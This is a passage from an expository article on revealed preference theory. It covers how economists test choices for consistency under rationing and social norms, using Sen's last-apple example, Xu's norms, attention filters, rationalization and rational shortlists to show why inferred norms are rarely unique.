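Apart from such cases, a constraint can leave a trace only if it changes over time or with the menu, as the polite guest's norm does, and even then it may not. If the sugar shopper had only £8 in April, she would buy (1, 7) under the limit. She could have afforded that bundle in March, when it would have cost £9, but she could not have afforded (3, 6) in April, when it would also have cost £9. Her record would therefore satisfy GARP, even though the limit was new and stopped her from buying (4, 4).

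### Testing for rationing

When economists know that a government or shop has rationed some goods, they can build the ration into the test. Varian (1983), in *Non-parametric Tests of Consumer Behaviour*, included a rationing model among tests that assume no mathematical form for utility. Lahiri (1993), in *Revealed Preference Under Rationing*, extended the weak axiom and the strong axiom, a close relative of GARP, to rationed markets, and showed that if demand in these markets satisfies the strong axiom, a utility function can represent it.

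In 2009, Forges and Minelli proved a more general version of Afriat's theorem. They replaced the cost of a bundle with a function g_t, which is zero or negative for bundles the consumer could have had on occasion t and positive for the rest. For the sugar shopper in April, g can be the larger of the bundle's cost minus her £10 and its sugar minus 1 kg. The bundle (3, 6) is £1 under her budget and 2 kg over the sugar limit, so g is 2. The inequality for April changes from u_M ≤ u_A − λ_A to u_M ≤ u_A + 2λ_A. Both inequalities then hold with, for example, u_M = 1, u_A = 0 and both multipliers equal to 1.

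When economists only suspect rationing, as is often the case, they can check whether a higher virtual price for the suspect good would make the record consistent. If sugar had cost £v per kg in April, the shopper's April bundle would have cost v + 9 and the March bundle 3v + 6. At any virtual price above £1.50, the March bundle would have cost more than the one she bought, which removes the violation. Under her actual utility the virtual price is £9, because with 1 kg of sugar and 9 kg of flour she would give up flour for sugar at a rate of nine to one, so the lower bound of £1.50 inferred from the record is loose.

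The record also doesn't show which month had the rationing. Suppose the economist guesses that the shop limited flour to 6 kg in March and sold freely in April. The shopper then couldn't have bought (1, 9) in March, so that comparison no longer applies and the violation also disappears. An economist who allowed for limits on every good in every month could explain any record by supposing that each customer bought as much of everything as they could. A test for suspected rationing therefore has to restrict which goods or months might have been rationed.

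A consistency test also has to allow for ordinary mistakes. In *A revealed preference test of rationing a Monte Carlo analysis*, Fleissig and Whitney (2015) designed a linear-programming test that uses an efficiency index to treat some violations as almost optimal choices, and found binding rationing of food and other services in British data. They also used simulated data to check whether the test could separate violations caused by rationing from those caused by random error, and report that it has power against measurement error. This distinction matters because ignoring rationing can distort estimates of demand. In *Estimating demand elasticities under rationing* (2014), they found that estimates of how households substituted between goods were misleading if they ignored rationing, while estimates based on virtual prices were close to pre-war ones.

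Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention*, consider the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the agent's utility on each occasion and wants to recover the constraint. A machine that learns constraints from demonstrations is usually in the same position. Their theorem gives inequalities much like Afriat's for deciding whether any suitable constraint exists, and a formula for building one. If the sugar shopper's utility is known, the formula can give the constraint that sugar times flour must not exceed 18 in March or 9 in April. This forbids every bundle she would have preferred to the one she bought. The real constraints, a budget in both months and a limit on sugar in April, are very different. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy point out that their method does not identify the original constraints.

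### Giving according to GARP

Economists have applied these tests to behaviour that many people would attribute to a norm. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. Each student faced eight budgets, or eleven in the last session. The value of a token to each person varied between budgets, so giving the other student a dollar could cost from 25 cents to $4. At the end, the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid out the money.

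When each dollar given cost the giver a dollar, students gave away 23% of the total on average. Only 18 of the 176 students violated GARP, and a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violations for 14 of them. Three scored below 0.95 on the CCEI (0.92, 0.91 and 0.83), so the sugar shopper would have been among the worst performers. Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism is rational, in the sense that a well-behaved utility function over the two payoffs could have generated almost all the students' choices.

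Forty students kept everything, 25 always gave both people exactly the same payoff, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would earn more from them. The other hundred came close to one of these patterns. Andreoni and Miller describe the equal splitters with a utility equal to the smaller of the two payoffs. But a fixed rule that permits only equal payoffs would have produced the same 25 records, however much the students wanted to keep. The students' consistency is good evidence that people don't give erratically, but it doesn't show whether they give because they want to or because they think they must.

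Passing a consistency test is stronger evidence of consistent choice when the budgets make it easy to fail. When Andreoni and Miller simulated students choosing at random, 78% violated the axioms on eight budgets and 95% on eleven, so an easy test does not explain the real students' results. Grocery records can provide a much weaker test. In an American panel of 480 households, Seror found that purchases sampled from two different households were consistent with a single preference with an average probability of 0.99.

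Some students also broke the assumption that more is better. In the last session, 34 of them saw fixed divisions of tokens and chose how much every token would be worth, from nothing to 10 cents. Eight chose less than the maximum at least once, mostly when the other person was due to get far more than they were, giving up their own money to narrow the gap. Four of the eight made choices that still fitted a convex preference, though one in which more money isn't always better.

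### Explaining a failure

If a shopper's choices violate GARP, at least one of these assumptions is false: she had a single stable preference, she always preferred more to less, she chose freely from the budgets the economist had in mind, and her choices were recorded accurately. The sugar shopper's record came from a hidden limit, but a change of taste would produce it too. If by April she had wanted to spend only a tenth of her money on sugar, she would have bought (1, 9) without any limit. A clerk could also have produced the record by entering another customer's purchase under her name.

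Echenique notes that sufficiently unstable preferences can explain any data. Unrestricted hidden constraints or unrestricted error can too. Violations are common even where nobody suspects a norm. Andreoni and Miller cite two experiments by Sippel in which people chose among eight goods, ranging from Coca-Cola to video games, and 95% of them violated GARP. It seems unlikely that all of these people were following unstated rules about the goods. Some may not have noticed small differences between bundles, which is how Dziewulski interprets the CCEI.

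The economist may also observe only some of what a person buys. Varian showed in 1988 that no such record can refute utility maximization, because changes in the unseen purchases could account for any apparent contradiction. Heufer and van Bruggen (2016), in *Afriat in the Lab*, showed that the tests can refute it if unseen prices and spending stay constant, as they normally do during an hour in a laboratory but may not over a month of shopping.

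The economist needs evidence beyond the shopper's two purchases to decide between a limit, a change of taste and a clerk's mistake. If the shop's records show that dozens of other customers also bought exactly 1 kg of sugar in April, and that many of them had bought more in March, a limit is much more likely than a simultaneous change of taste.

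## Rational choice under a norm, and why the norm is rarely unique

An observer can't detect a permanent limit on sugar from a shopper's purchases, because the limit applies on every visit. A rule against taking the last apple is easier to detect, because it applies to only some baskets of fruit. Economists can test whether someone's choices fit such a norm when the observer already knows the norm. When the observer has to infer the norm from the choices, several norms almost always fit, and they can imply different preferences.

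### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a dinner guest who is passed a fruit basket holding one apple. She would like it, but she decides to behave decently and takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one, because that would have left one for somebody else.

Write C(S) for the set of options the guest chooses from a menu S. (It is a set because she might be equally happy with several options.) Her choices are:

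- C({nothing, apple 1}) = {nothing}
- C({nothing, apple 1, apple 2}) = {apple 1}

These choices fail the test of rationalizability described earlier, which economists call *contraction consistency*, Sen's condition α or Chernoff's condition. The guest chooses apple 1 from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, describe this condition as one of the weakest consistency conditions in the literature. The guest also violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, since she takes the apple when she could take nothing from the larger menu, but takes nothing when she could take the apple from the smaller one.

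Sen sees nothing irrational in this. Both choices make sense under the rule, though an observer who doesn't know it could think she chooses erratically. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. A guest who took an apple from both baskets would pass the consistency test, even if she had meant to leave the last apple and so failed by her own standard. In another essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen argues that it is.

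Economists still use the example. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) cites it to argue that a society's ranking of two policies may reasonably depend on which other policies are feasible.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a similar reversal in 1957. A diner offered steak or fish orders fish. The waiter then mentions that frogs' legs and snails are also available, and the diner switches to steak, reasoning that only good restaurants serve those dishes and only a good restaurant can be trusted with steak. The diner learns something from the menu, as the guest does from an offer of cocaine. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that the diner cares about the quality of the steak, which can be described without mentioning the menu, whereas the guest with the apple cares about whether it is the last one, and that can't be described without mentioning the basket.

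### Testing choices against a known norm

Bossert and Suzumura reply to Sen by keeping the consistency tests but applying them only to options the norm permits. They represent a norm as a set N of pairs, each containing a menu and an option that must not be chosen from it. The rule about the last apple needs only one pair here, ({nothing, apple 1}, apple 1). Any set of pairs counts as a norm as long as every menu keeps at least one permitted option. The remaining options on a menu form its permitted set, which Bossert and Suzumura call the *admissible set*.

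A record is *N-rationalizable* if there is a single preference under which, on every menu, the person chooses exactly those permitted options that are at least as good as every other permitted option. The preference may rank forbidden options anywhere. If N is empty, this is ordinary rationalizability.

To test a record, the observer first works out what it reveals. As in the purchase tests, choosing x when y was available reveals that x is at least as good as y, but here y counts as available only if the norm permitted it. Bossert and Suzumura then prove that a record is N-rationalizable if and only if it meets this condition:

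> If x is permitted on a menu, and the record reveals x to be at least as good as every permitted option on that menu, then the person chooses x from it.

Suppose the observer knows of no norm and treats every option as permitted. The guest's choice from the larger basket reveals that she likes apple 1 at least as much as nothing, so the condition requires her to choose apple 1 from the smaller basket. She doesn't, so the record violates the condition. Once the observer adds the norm, which forbids taking apple 1 from the smaller basket, the condition no longer requires her to take it. The record then satisfies the condition and shows that she likes an apple at least as much as nothing.

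The first half of the proof shows that every N-rationalizable record meets the condition. Suppose some preference explains the record. Whenever the person chose x while y was permitted, that preference must rank x at least as high as y. So if the record reveals x to be at least as good as every permitted option on a menu, the preference also ranks x at least as high as each of them, and the person must choose x.

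If the record meets the condition, the observer can use the revealed preference itself as the explanation. By definition, anything the person chose from a menu is revealed to be at least as good as every permitted option on it. The condition ensures the converse, that the person chose every permitted option revealed to be at least as good as all the permitted options on the menu.

The preference in this theorem need not be transitive, so it might rank x above y, y above z and z above x. For a complete and transitive ranking, Bossert and Suzumura strengthen the condition by also counting indirect comparisons, as GARP does. The proof is otherwise the same.

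A person can fail this test. Suppose the observer knows that the norm is never to take the last fruit of any kind. The guest takes apple 1 from a basket containing apples 1 and 2, but takes nothing when the basket also contains one pear. The norm forbids taking the pear, so the permitted set is the same in both cases: nothing, apple 1 and apple 2. No preference can explain why she chose differently from the same permitted set.

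But the observer can run the test only after someone has supplied N. She can then use the theorem to check whether the guest is doing the best she can within that norm, much as an economist who already knows about the limit on sugar can use the purchase test.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that Bossert and Suzumura assume people never break the norm. In their example, a man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years takes the last mango from a tray at a party, although he would have left the last pear. He cares about manners, but he wants the mango more. They also argue that some considerations depend on the menu without forbidding anything. An arbitrator who divides gains between two people may look at how far each falls short of the most they could have got. If the range of possible divisions shrinks so that the old settlement would give one of them the most they could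 still get, the arbitrator may choose a new settlement that disappoints both a little, but it would be odd to say that a norm had banned the old one.

In their own approach, the observer decides, for each option, which menus make choosing it a different act. Taking an apple from a basket of two might be the same act as taking one from a basket of three, but a different act from taking the last one. The observer then tests the person's choices among acts. If the menu never changes the act, this is the ordinary test. If every menu turns every option into a new act, no act appears on two menus, so no record of choices can fail the test.

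The strength of the test therefore depends on which acts the observer treats as different, and the choices alone don't determine that. For this reason Bhattacharyya and colleagues think Sen's argument still holds despite all such repairs, including their own, so the observer still has to look into the guest's motives.

### Recognising a norm of a known kind

An observer who doesn't know the norm may still know roughly what kind to expect. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, studied a person who takes the second-largest slice of cake if one slice is larger than all the rest, and otherwise takes one of the slices tied for largest. They found conditions, stated only in terms of choices, that hold exactly when someone follows this rule. An observer who saw the person choose from enough different plates of cake could use these conditions to test whether the person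 follows the rule, without being told about it.

Bossert and Suzumura found that Baigent and Gaertner stated the rule differently in words and in symbols. If two slices tie for largest, the verbal version lets the person take either, while the formal version requires the person's choice set to contain both. With slices of 100, 100 and 80 grams, someone who would only ever take the 100-gram slice on the left obeys the verbal version but breaks the formal one. Baigent and Gaertner's conditions characterize the formal version, so the verbal version still had no characterization when Bossert and Suzumura wrote.

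Bossert and Suzumura also doubt that the rule captures politeness in general. Suppose the basket holds one apple and one orange, and the guest prefers apples. Under the rule, she must take the orange, her second favourite. But if everyone else at the table prefers oranges, taking the only orange is not considerate.

Xu (2007), in *Norm-Constrained Choices*, puts several such rules into one framework, with the same two steps that Sen described in 1997: reject the unacceptable options, then take the best of what remains. Xu assumes that the person never ranks two options equally and takes at most one, and allows the person to take nothing at all. He considers four norms:

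- *Modesty* rejects the best option on the menu.
- The *median* norm rejects the better half of the menu, or just under half if the number of options is odd, so the person ends up in the middle. Xu connects this with the Confucian teaching that people should strike a balance.
- *Protest* rejects any option that the person would refuse if it were the only one available.
- *Weak protest* rejects the whole menu if the person would refuse each of its options on its own, and otherwise rejects nothing.

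Xu uses Sen's example of protest, in which someone reads the government newspaper when several papers are available but refuses it once the government bans the others. This reader fits the weak version but not the stronger one, under which anyone who refuses the government paper when it is the only one must also refuse it when there are others.

Modesty and the median norm are easy to confuse. Suppose a person prefers larger slices of cake:

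| Slices on the plate (grams) | Choice with no norm | Choice under modesty | Choice under the median norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | Nothing | 120 |
| 120, 100 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 120, 100, 80 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 120, 100, 80, 60 | 120 | 100 | 80 |

An observer could not tell the two norms apart from plates with two or three slices, however many they saw. They could tell which norm applied if they saw a plate with one slice or four.

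For each norm, Xu gives axioms that a complete record satisfies if and only if the person could be following it. Modesty has five:

1. From a menu with one option, the person takes nothing.
2. From a menu with two or more options, the person takes something.
3. Every menu with three or more options contains a reference option, which the person doesn't choose. As long as the reference option and the chosen option both remain, taking away other options doesn't change the choice.
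4. If the person takes x when the only alternative is y, and also when the only alternative is z, then the person does not take x from the menu of all three.
5. Suppose the person passes over x on some menu, and also passes over x when the only alternative is whatever they took from that menu. Then they pass over x when it is paired with any other option on that menu.

The fourth axiom reverses what economists normally expect, that an option chosen over each of two others will also be chosen when all three are available. The modest person takes the 80-gram slice over either the 100-gram or the 120-gram slice, but takes the 100-gram slice when all three are on the plate.

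Xu's proof starts with choices between two options. A modest person takes the worse of the two, so the observer can rank x above y whenever the person takes y from the pair. The axioms guarantee that these comparisons contain no cycles, so they form a ranking. The axioms also make the top-ranked option on each larger menu its reference option. Suppose the person took something ranked third or lower from such a menu. By the third axiom, they would still take it if only the two top-ranked options remained alongside it. But they also take it when it is paired with either of those two, and the fourth axiom forbids that combination. So the person always takes the second-ranked option, as modesty requires.

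In this sense Xu's norms are "revealed", because nobody tells the observer that the 120-gram slice is the one a modest person must leave. But the observer must assume that the norm is modesty. Someone who took the smaller slice from every pair might just want less cake, and only their choices from plates with more than two slices count against that explanation.

A reversal can also occur without a norm. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026) considers choices made by two agents, one of whom chooses from small menus and the other from large ones. If a couple shares a basket, the partner who dislikes fruit might choose from the small menus and the partner who loves apples from the large ones. Together they would take nothing from a basket with one apple but take an apple from a basket with two, as Sen's guest does.

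More data can rule this out. The paper proves that two such agents can account for a record if and only if it violates contraction consistency at most once as a menu shrinks step by step. The modest cake-eater violates it twice:

- From slices of 120, 100, 80 and 60 grams, they take 100.
- After someone removes the 120-gram slice, they take 80, although the 100-gram slice is still there.
- After someone removes the 100-gram slice, they take 60, although the 80-gram slice is still there.

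The couple hands over from one partner to the other only once, so it can't produce both reversals.

### A norm that fits any behaviour

Suppose the observer does not know what kind of norm to expect and will consider any set of forbidden pairs. *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm* (Yamamori, 2013) shows that some norm will then explain any behaviour.

Any record of choices can be explained by a norm that forbids everything the person didn't choose from each menu, combined with indifference between all options. The norm is legitimate because the person chose something from every menu, so every menu keeps a permitted option. Since the person is indifferent, all the permitted options are equally good and the person should choose all of them, which matches the record exactly. Yamamori calls this explanation, in which the norm alone determines every choice, the trivial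 rationalization.

If the person took exactly one option from each menu, any ranking fits, so the observer doesn't even need to assume indifference. Yamamori concludes that Bossert and Suzumura's theory cannot distinguish rational from irrational behaviour unless something limits the norms an observer may consider.

Even if an observer dismisses the trivial norm as too extreme, more than one sensible norm may remain, as Yamamori's second reading of the apples shows. In this reading, the guest doesn't want an apple. When the basket holds two, she takes one because refusing would be rude to her host. If there is only one, she can decline while pretending to think of the other guests, so she takes nothing, as she prefers. The norm is to avoid embarrassing the host, and it forbids only taking nothing when there are two apples.

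It is possible to count every norm that fits Sen's two choices. The norm must permit what the guest chose, so the only open questions are whether it forbids apple 1 in the small basket, nothing in the large basket, and apple 2 in the large basket. That gives eight candidates. The answer about apple 2 never causes a contradiction, because the guest may like apple 1 better. The other two answers combine as follows:

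| Taking the only apple | Taking nothing when there are two | What the guest wants |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Permitted | An apple rather than nothing |
| Permitted | Forbidden | Nothing rather than an apple |
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Could be either |
| Permitted | Permitted | No preference fits |

Each row covers two of the eight norms, so six fit her choices. If she has a fixed ranking and complies with some norm, these choices establish that the norm forbids taking the last apple, leaving a full basket untouched, or both. But they don't show whether she likes apples. If she later finds a single apple in her own kitchen, where no norm applies, she will eat it if the first row is correct and leave it if the second is.

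### When only one norm fits

Yamamori also shows that the trivial norm is the only one that fits a record if and only if every two options that appear together on some menu are *linked*. Two options are linked if the person chose both of them from the same menu, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

Suppose a guest is equally willing to take the apple or the pear when offered those two, and equally willing to take the pear or the plum. When offered all three, she will take only the pear. She must like the apple as much as the pear and the pear as much as the plum, so she likes all three equally. The only possible reason for her to refuse the apple and the plum from the full menu is that a norm forbids them there.

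In general, if a person chose two options from the same menu, each must be at least as good as everything permitted there, including the other, so the person likes them equally. The same is true of any two options linked by a chain of such pairs. If all the options on a menu are linked in this way, the person likes them all equally and would choose every permitted one, so the norm must forbid any they did not choose.

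If some menu contains two options that are not linked, a second norm always fits the person's choices. The person chose some option w from that menu, and at least one of the two unlinked options is not linked to w; call it z. The person can't have chosen z from this menu, because that would have linked it to w. The second norm differs from the trivial norm only in permitting z on this menu. It fits if the person ranks w and everything linked to it at the top, with all other options tied below. The person then makes the same choices, but rejects z because it ranks below w, whereas under the trivial norm z was forbidden.

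This condition fails whenever the person takes a single option from every menu and at least one menu offers two or more, because no two options are then linked. Most real records look like this, since people usually take one piece of fruit from a table and one basket of goods from a shop. An observer could watch a guest choose from the same tray for a week and count both Monday's apple and Tuesday's pear as choices from it. But that assumes the guest is indifferent between them, and her tastes might have changed overnight.

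Yamamori suggests limiting the norms in advance, for example to those that respect some ethical ranking of the options. Baigent's *Choice, norms and revealed preference* similarly recommends studying particular classes of norms, because choices made under norms in general may or may not look like the pursuit of a preference. *Revealed norm obedience* (Tutić, 2015) considers one such class, norms that prescribe choices in some situations and leave people to follow their preferences in the rest.

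### Choosing the menu in private

An observer can also learn from which menu a person chooses in private and what they then choose from it in public. *Norms and Emotions* (Saruya and Yagasaki, 2024) models these two choices. The norm in the model forbids nothing, but the person compares their own act with what they think others typically do, and feels pride if it is more admirable and shame if it is less.

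Imagine that a charity collector is walking up the street and a resident can either stay at home or slip out. Suppose that keeping $10 is worth 5 units of satisfaction to her and giving it away is worth 0, before any pride or shame. Shame counts in full and pride counts half. Two residents with these tastes might both give, for different reasons:

- The first thinks that her neighbours give, and that giving is 8 units more admirable than refusing. Refusing at the door would leave her with 5 − 8 = −3, so she gives and ends up with 0. If she had slipped out, she would have had 5.
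- The second thinks that her neighbours refuse, and that giving is 12 units more admirable. Giving earns her half of 12, which is 6, while refusing or slipping out would be worth 5.

An observer at the door sees both residents give $10. An observer who also knows who tried to avoid the collector can tell that the first resident gave from shame and the second from pride. Saruya and Yagasaki point out that an observer who saw only the donations might wrongly conclude that the collector's visit had made both residents better off.

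Evidence of this kind would also distinguish the two readings of the apple example. Suppose the guest can choose her seat before dinner, without anyone noticing, and knows that a basket with two apples will be passed around only one end of the table. She will sit at that end if she wants an apple and merely avoids taking the last one, but at the other end if she takes apples only to spare the host's feelings.

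## Assumptions about norms that make inference possible

An observer who will consider any norm can explain any behaviour, so to learn anything from a record of behaviour, the observer must rule out some norms in advance. Economists do this with models based on Sen's two steps, in which an agent narrows the menu to a permitted set and then chooses from it. The models limit how the permitted set may change from one menu to another.

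Much of this work is about shoppers who overlook products. The same mathematics can describe people who obey rules, because people won't choose an option they have overlooked or think is forbidden. Below, "permitted set" covers both cases.

### Attention filters

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that if a shopper hasn't noticed a product, taking it off the shelf doesn't change which other products the shopper notices. In the notation used earlier, the permitted set P is an *attention filter* if

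P(A without x) = P(A) whenever x is on menu A but not in P(A).

Suppose a shopper buys x, the shop stops selling y, and the shopper then switches from x to something else. If the shopper had not noticed y, its removal would not have changed the set of products they were choosing from, and they would still buy x. So they must have noticed y, and because they bought x anyway, they prefer x to y. If they later buy y when x is for sale, they must have overlooked x.

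Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that an observer with a complete record can learn nothing more about preferences than these comparisons and the chains they form. The choices fit the model if and only if the comparisons contain no cycle.

They give the example of a supermarket with four products, say cereals. A customer likes granola best, then muesli, then oats, then bran, but only visits the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop puts bran and oats there whenever it has them. It never puts bran and muesli in the same aisle, because the boxes are too big, and it puts granola in the first aisle only if there is space left.

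| For sale | In the first aisle | Customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| Granola, muesli, oats, bran | Oats, bran | Oats |
| Granola, muesli, oats | Muesli, oats | Muesli |
| Granola, muesli | Granola, muesli | Granola |
| Muesli, bran | Bran | Bran |

An observer who doesn't know about the aisles can infer that the customer prefers oats to bran, because removing bran makes the customer switch away from oats. Removing oats makes the customer switch away from muesli, so the customer prefers muesli to oats, and therefore to bran. This is correct, even though the customer never buys muesli when bran is for sale. An observer who used only the last row would wrongly conclude that the customer prefers bran to muesli.

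The assumption is weak. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) recount in *Limited attention and models of choice* that it can explain any choices from three options and their subsets. With four options, it explains 324 of the 864 possible patterns, treating patterns that differ only in the options' names as the same. If removing an unchosen option never changes the choice, the observer learns nothing about preferences, because the shopper may have noticed only the product they bought.

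### Rationalization

Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013), in *Rationalization*, model people who choose the option they like best among those they can justify to themselves. Each person has a set of *rationales*, or stories about why some options are better than others, and can justify an option if at least one rationale ranks it above everything else on the menu. The rationales can conflict with each other and with what the person wants.

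In their example, a woman likes going to the cinema more than working, and working more than visiting a relative in hospital. She has two possible rationales: her work is pressing, so it comes first, or it isn't, so the visit comes first, then the cinema, then work. If she can only work or go to the cinema, she goes to the cinema and tells herself that work can wait. If she can also visit her relative, neither rationale puts the cinema first, so she stays at work.

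A rationale that ranks an option above everything else on a large menu also ranks it first on any smaller menu that contains it, so an option permitted on the large menu is also permitted on the smaller one. Cherepanov and colleagues show the converse, that whenever permitted sets have this property, some set of rationales can produce them.

Suppose a person chooses y from a large menu, and x from a smaller menu that contains both. Since y was permitted on the large menu, it was also permitted on the smaller one, so the person prefers x to y. But they didn't choose x from the large menu, so x can't have been permitted there. In the example, the observer can infer that the woman prefers the cinema to work, and that she couldn't justify going to the cinema when she could have visited her relative. Her choices don't show how much she likes hospital visits.

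The theory can also show that a plausible conclusion needs more evidence. In a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues, people chose between watching a film alone and watching one with a person in a wheelchair. They tended to join the other person when the films were the same, but to watch alone when the films were different. This suggests that they wanted to avoid the person in the wheelchair and used the film as an excuse.

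Cherepanov and colleagues consider someone who makes these choices:

- Film 1 alone over film 2 alone
- Film 2 alone over film 1 with the other person
- Film 1 with the other person over film 1 alone
- Film 2 alone when all three are available

The first and last choices reveal that this person prefers film 1 alone to film 2 alone, but two explanations remain possible. The person might like company least and be unable to justify avoiding it when the films are the same, or they might like company most and be unable to justify it when they could watch film 2 alone. The observer can decide between these explanations by assuming that a particular option was permitted on a particular menu. For example, if the person could have justified joining the other viewer when the alternative was film 2 alone, then they chose film 2 because they wanted to avoid company.

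Evidence for such assumptions might come from what people say, or from their belonging to a religious group that values helping others. According to Cherepanov and colleagues, assuming that an option was forbidden doesn't help in the same way. If the person didn't choose that option, the same preferences can explain the choice whether or not the option was forbidden.

### Rational shortlists

In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), Manzini and Mariotti model a person who applies two fixed sets of comparisons in order. The person first removes every option that the first set ranks below another option on the menu, then uses the second set to choose from what remains. If the first stage represents a norm, each of its rules has the form "do not take x when y is available".

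In their example, an arbitrator can choose among three allocations, A, B and C. C is better than A for at least one person and worse for nobody, so the arbitrator won't choose A when C is available. Otherwise the arbitrator chooses the fairest allocation, and considers A fairer than B and B fairer than C. When all three are available, C rules out A, so the arbitrator chooses B. When only two are available, the arbitrator chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. These pairwise choices form a cycle, although the arbitrator follows the same two principles every time.

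A complete record fits this model exactly when it satisfies two conditions. *Expansion* requires that a person who chooses the same option from each of two menus also chooses it from the two menus combined. *Weak WARP* requires that if a person chooses x over y when those are the only options, and also chooses x from a larger menu containing y, they never choose y from a menu that includes x and draws all its options from that larger menu.

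Dutta and Horan (2013), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, ask how much of each stage an observer can recover. They find two rules:

- If a person chooses x from a menu, and adding y leads them to choose something other than x or y, then y rules out x at the first stage.
- If a person chooses x from a menu that also contains y, but chooses y once more options are added, then x beats y at the second stage.

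The arbitrator chooses A over B, but switches to B when C is added. The first rule implies that C rules out A at the first stage, and the second implies that A beats B at the second stage. The observer also knows that B beats C, but can't tell at which stage. The first stage might contain only the ban on A when C is available, or also a ban on C when B is available. Dutta and Horan show that the possible first stages always lie between a smallest and a largest version like these. If a person's choices fit a single ranking, the first stage could contain none, all, or any part of that ranking.

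### The last apple under each assumption

The guest in Sen's example takes nothing when the basket contains only apple 1, but takes apple 1 when the basket also contains apple 2. Six norms fit these choices if the observer assumes nothing about how norms work.

Suppose the observer assumes that the permitted set is an attention filter, meaning that removing an excluded option leaves the set unchanged. Removing apple 2 makes the guest switch from apple 1 to nothing, so apple 2 was permitted in the fuller basket and she likes it less than apple 1. The observer still can't tell whether she wants an apple. She may want one but obey a rule against taking the last, or she may prefer to take nothing but have overlooked that option when the basket was fuller. Both explanations satisfy the definition. In the first, the only excluded option is the last apple, and removing it leaves "nothing", which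 was already the whole permitted set. In the second, the only excluded option is taking nothing from the fuller basket, and removing it leaves the two apples she was already considering.

Rationalization gives a definite answer. The guest took apple 1 from the fuller basket, so taking it was permitted there, and it must also have been permitted when it was the only apple. She left it when it was the only one, so she prefers taking nothing to taking the apple. Since she still took it when there were two, she must have been unable to justify taking nothing then. This is the reading Yamamori suggested, in which she takes an apple from a full basket to avoid embarrassing her host, and the theory excludes Sen's own reading.

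The shortlist model gives the same answer and also predicts that the guest would take apple 2 if it were the only apple. At the first stage, something in the fuller basket must have eliminated the option of taking nothing. It can't have been apple 1, because she takes nothing when that is the only apple, so it was apple 2. If she also takes nothing when apple 2 is the only apple, her choices violate Expansion and no shortlist can explain them.

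| Assumption | Does she want apple 1? | Norms that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 6 |
| Attention filter | Unknown | 3 |
| Rationalization | No | 2 |
| Rational shortlist | No | 2 |

The guest makes the same two choices in every row. The norm the observer infers depends on the assumption, and the observer can't tell from the choices which assumption is right.

### Which assumptions suit norms

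Masatlioglu and colleagues defend attention filters mainly as a model of inattention. A computer buyer who doesn't know a model exists, or that they have overlooked anything, won't notice when the shop withdraws it. The assumption also suits people who decide rationally what to look at. If a product was not worth examining before the shop withdrew a different, ignored product, it is not worth examining afterwards, unless the menu itself conveys information. Many shortcuts also satisfy the assumption, such as looking only at the three cheapest suppliers or the first page of search results.

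These arguments are less convincing for norms, because people usually know about the options they avoid. Given slices of 120, 100 and 80 grams, Xu's modest cake-eater is forbidden only the largest. If someone else takes that slice, the 100-gram slice becomes forbidden, so the permitted set isn't an attention filter.

Rationalization fails here too, because the 100-gram slice is permitted on the larger plate but not on the smaller one. But the cake-eater's choices from plates of two or three slices pass the tests for both models. The cake-eater takes 100 grams from the full plate, and 80 grams when the 120-gram slice is removed. An observer who assumes an attention filter concludes that the cake-eater prefers 100 grams to 120, while one who assumes rationalization concludes that the cake-eater prefers 80 grams to 100. Both are wrong, because the cake-eater would like the largest slice. Passing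 a model's test is therefore weak evidence that the model's conclusions about preferences are true.

Cherepanov and colleagues argue that an option gets harder to justify as the number of alternatives grows. In their example, a person may be able to justify killing someone if the only alternative is to die, but not if another action would avoid any death. This assumption suits norms of last resort, which permit an act only when nothing better is available, but not norms that permit an act *because* of what else is available, such as Sen's rule about the last apple. Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge this limit with Sen's example of a person who is reluctant to take the most comfortable chair. That person can justify taking the second most comfortable chair only while the best one is still free.

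Cherepanov and colleagues also describe a case that their theory of rationalization fits but explains poorly. In a field study by Berger and Smith, some donors made a small gift to a university when asked for one, but gave nothing when asked for either a small or a large gift. The theory implies that these donors preferred giving a little to giving nothing, but couldn't justify a small gift once a large one had been mentioned. Cherepanov and colleagues find it more plausible that people can justify a small gift in either case.

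A norm of last resort can satisfy both assumptions. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that a shortlist produces an attention filter if its first stage is transitive, meaning that if x rules out y and y rules out z, then x rules out z. An observer who is confident a norm works this way can draw both kinds of inference.

The assumption behind rationalization can also describe inattention. Lleras and colleagues apply it to products that compete for attention, since a product that is noticed on a crowded shelf should also be noticed on an emptier one. Choices alone can't distinguish their model from rationalization with a consistent preference ranking, but other evidence can. Cherepanov and colleagues discuss an anecdote about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a shop to buy an encyclopedia. He would have bought either of the two on sale if it had been the only one, but when he saw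 both, he bought neither. If Schelling told the story himself, he had presumably noticed both encyclopedias, so inattention is a poor explanation. He may have been unable to justify choosing one over the other.

Different ways of deciding can also produce the same choices when nobody is following a norm. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *Categorize Then Choose*, model people who simplify a long menu by discarding whole categories, such as every restaurant that isn't Italian. They prove that this model explains exactly the same complete records of choices as the basic form of rationalization, which allows cyclic preferences. But the models support different inferences. If a person chooses a Mexican restaurant over an Italian one when only those two are available, categorization implies that they prefer the Mexican restaurant. Under rationalization, they may have been unable to justify the Italian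 one, so the observer needs to see them choose the Italian restaurant from a larger menu before concluding the same.

### When choices vary from day to day

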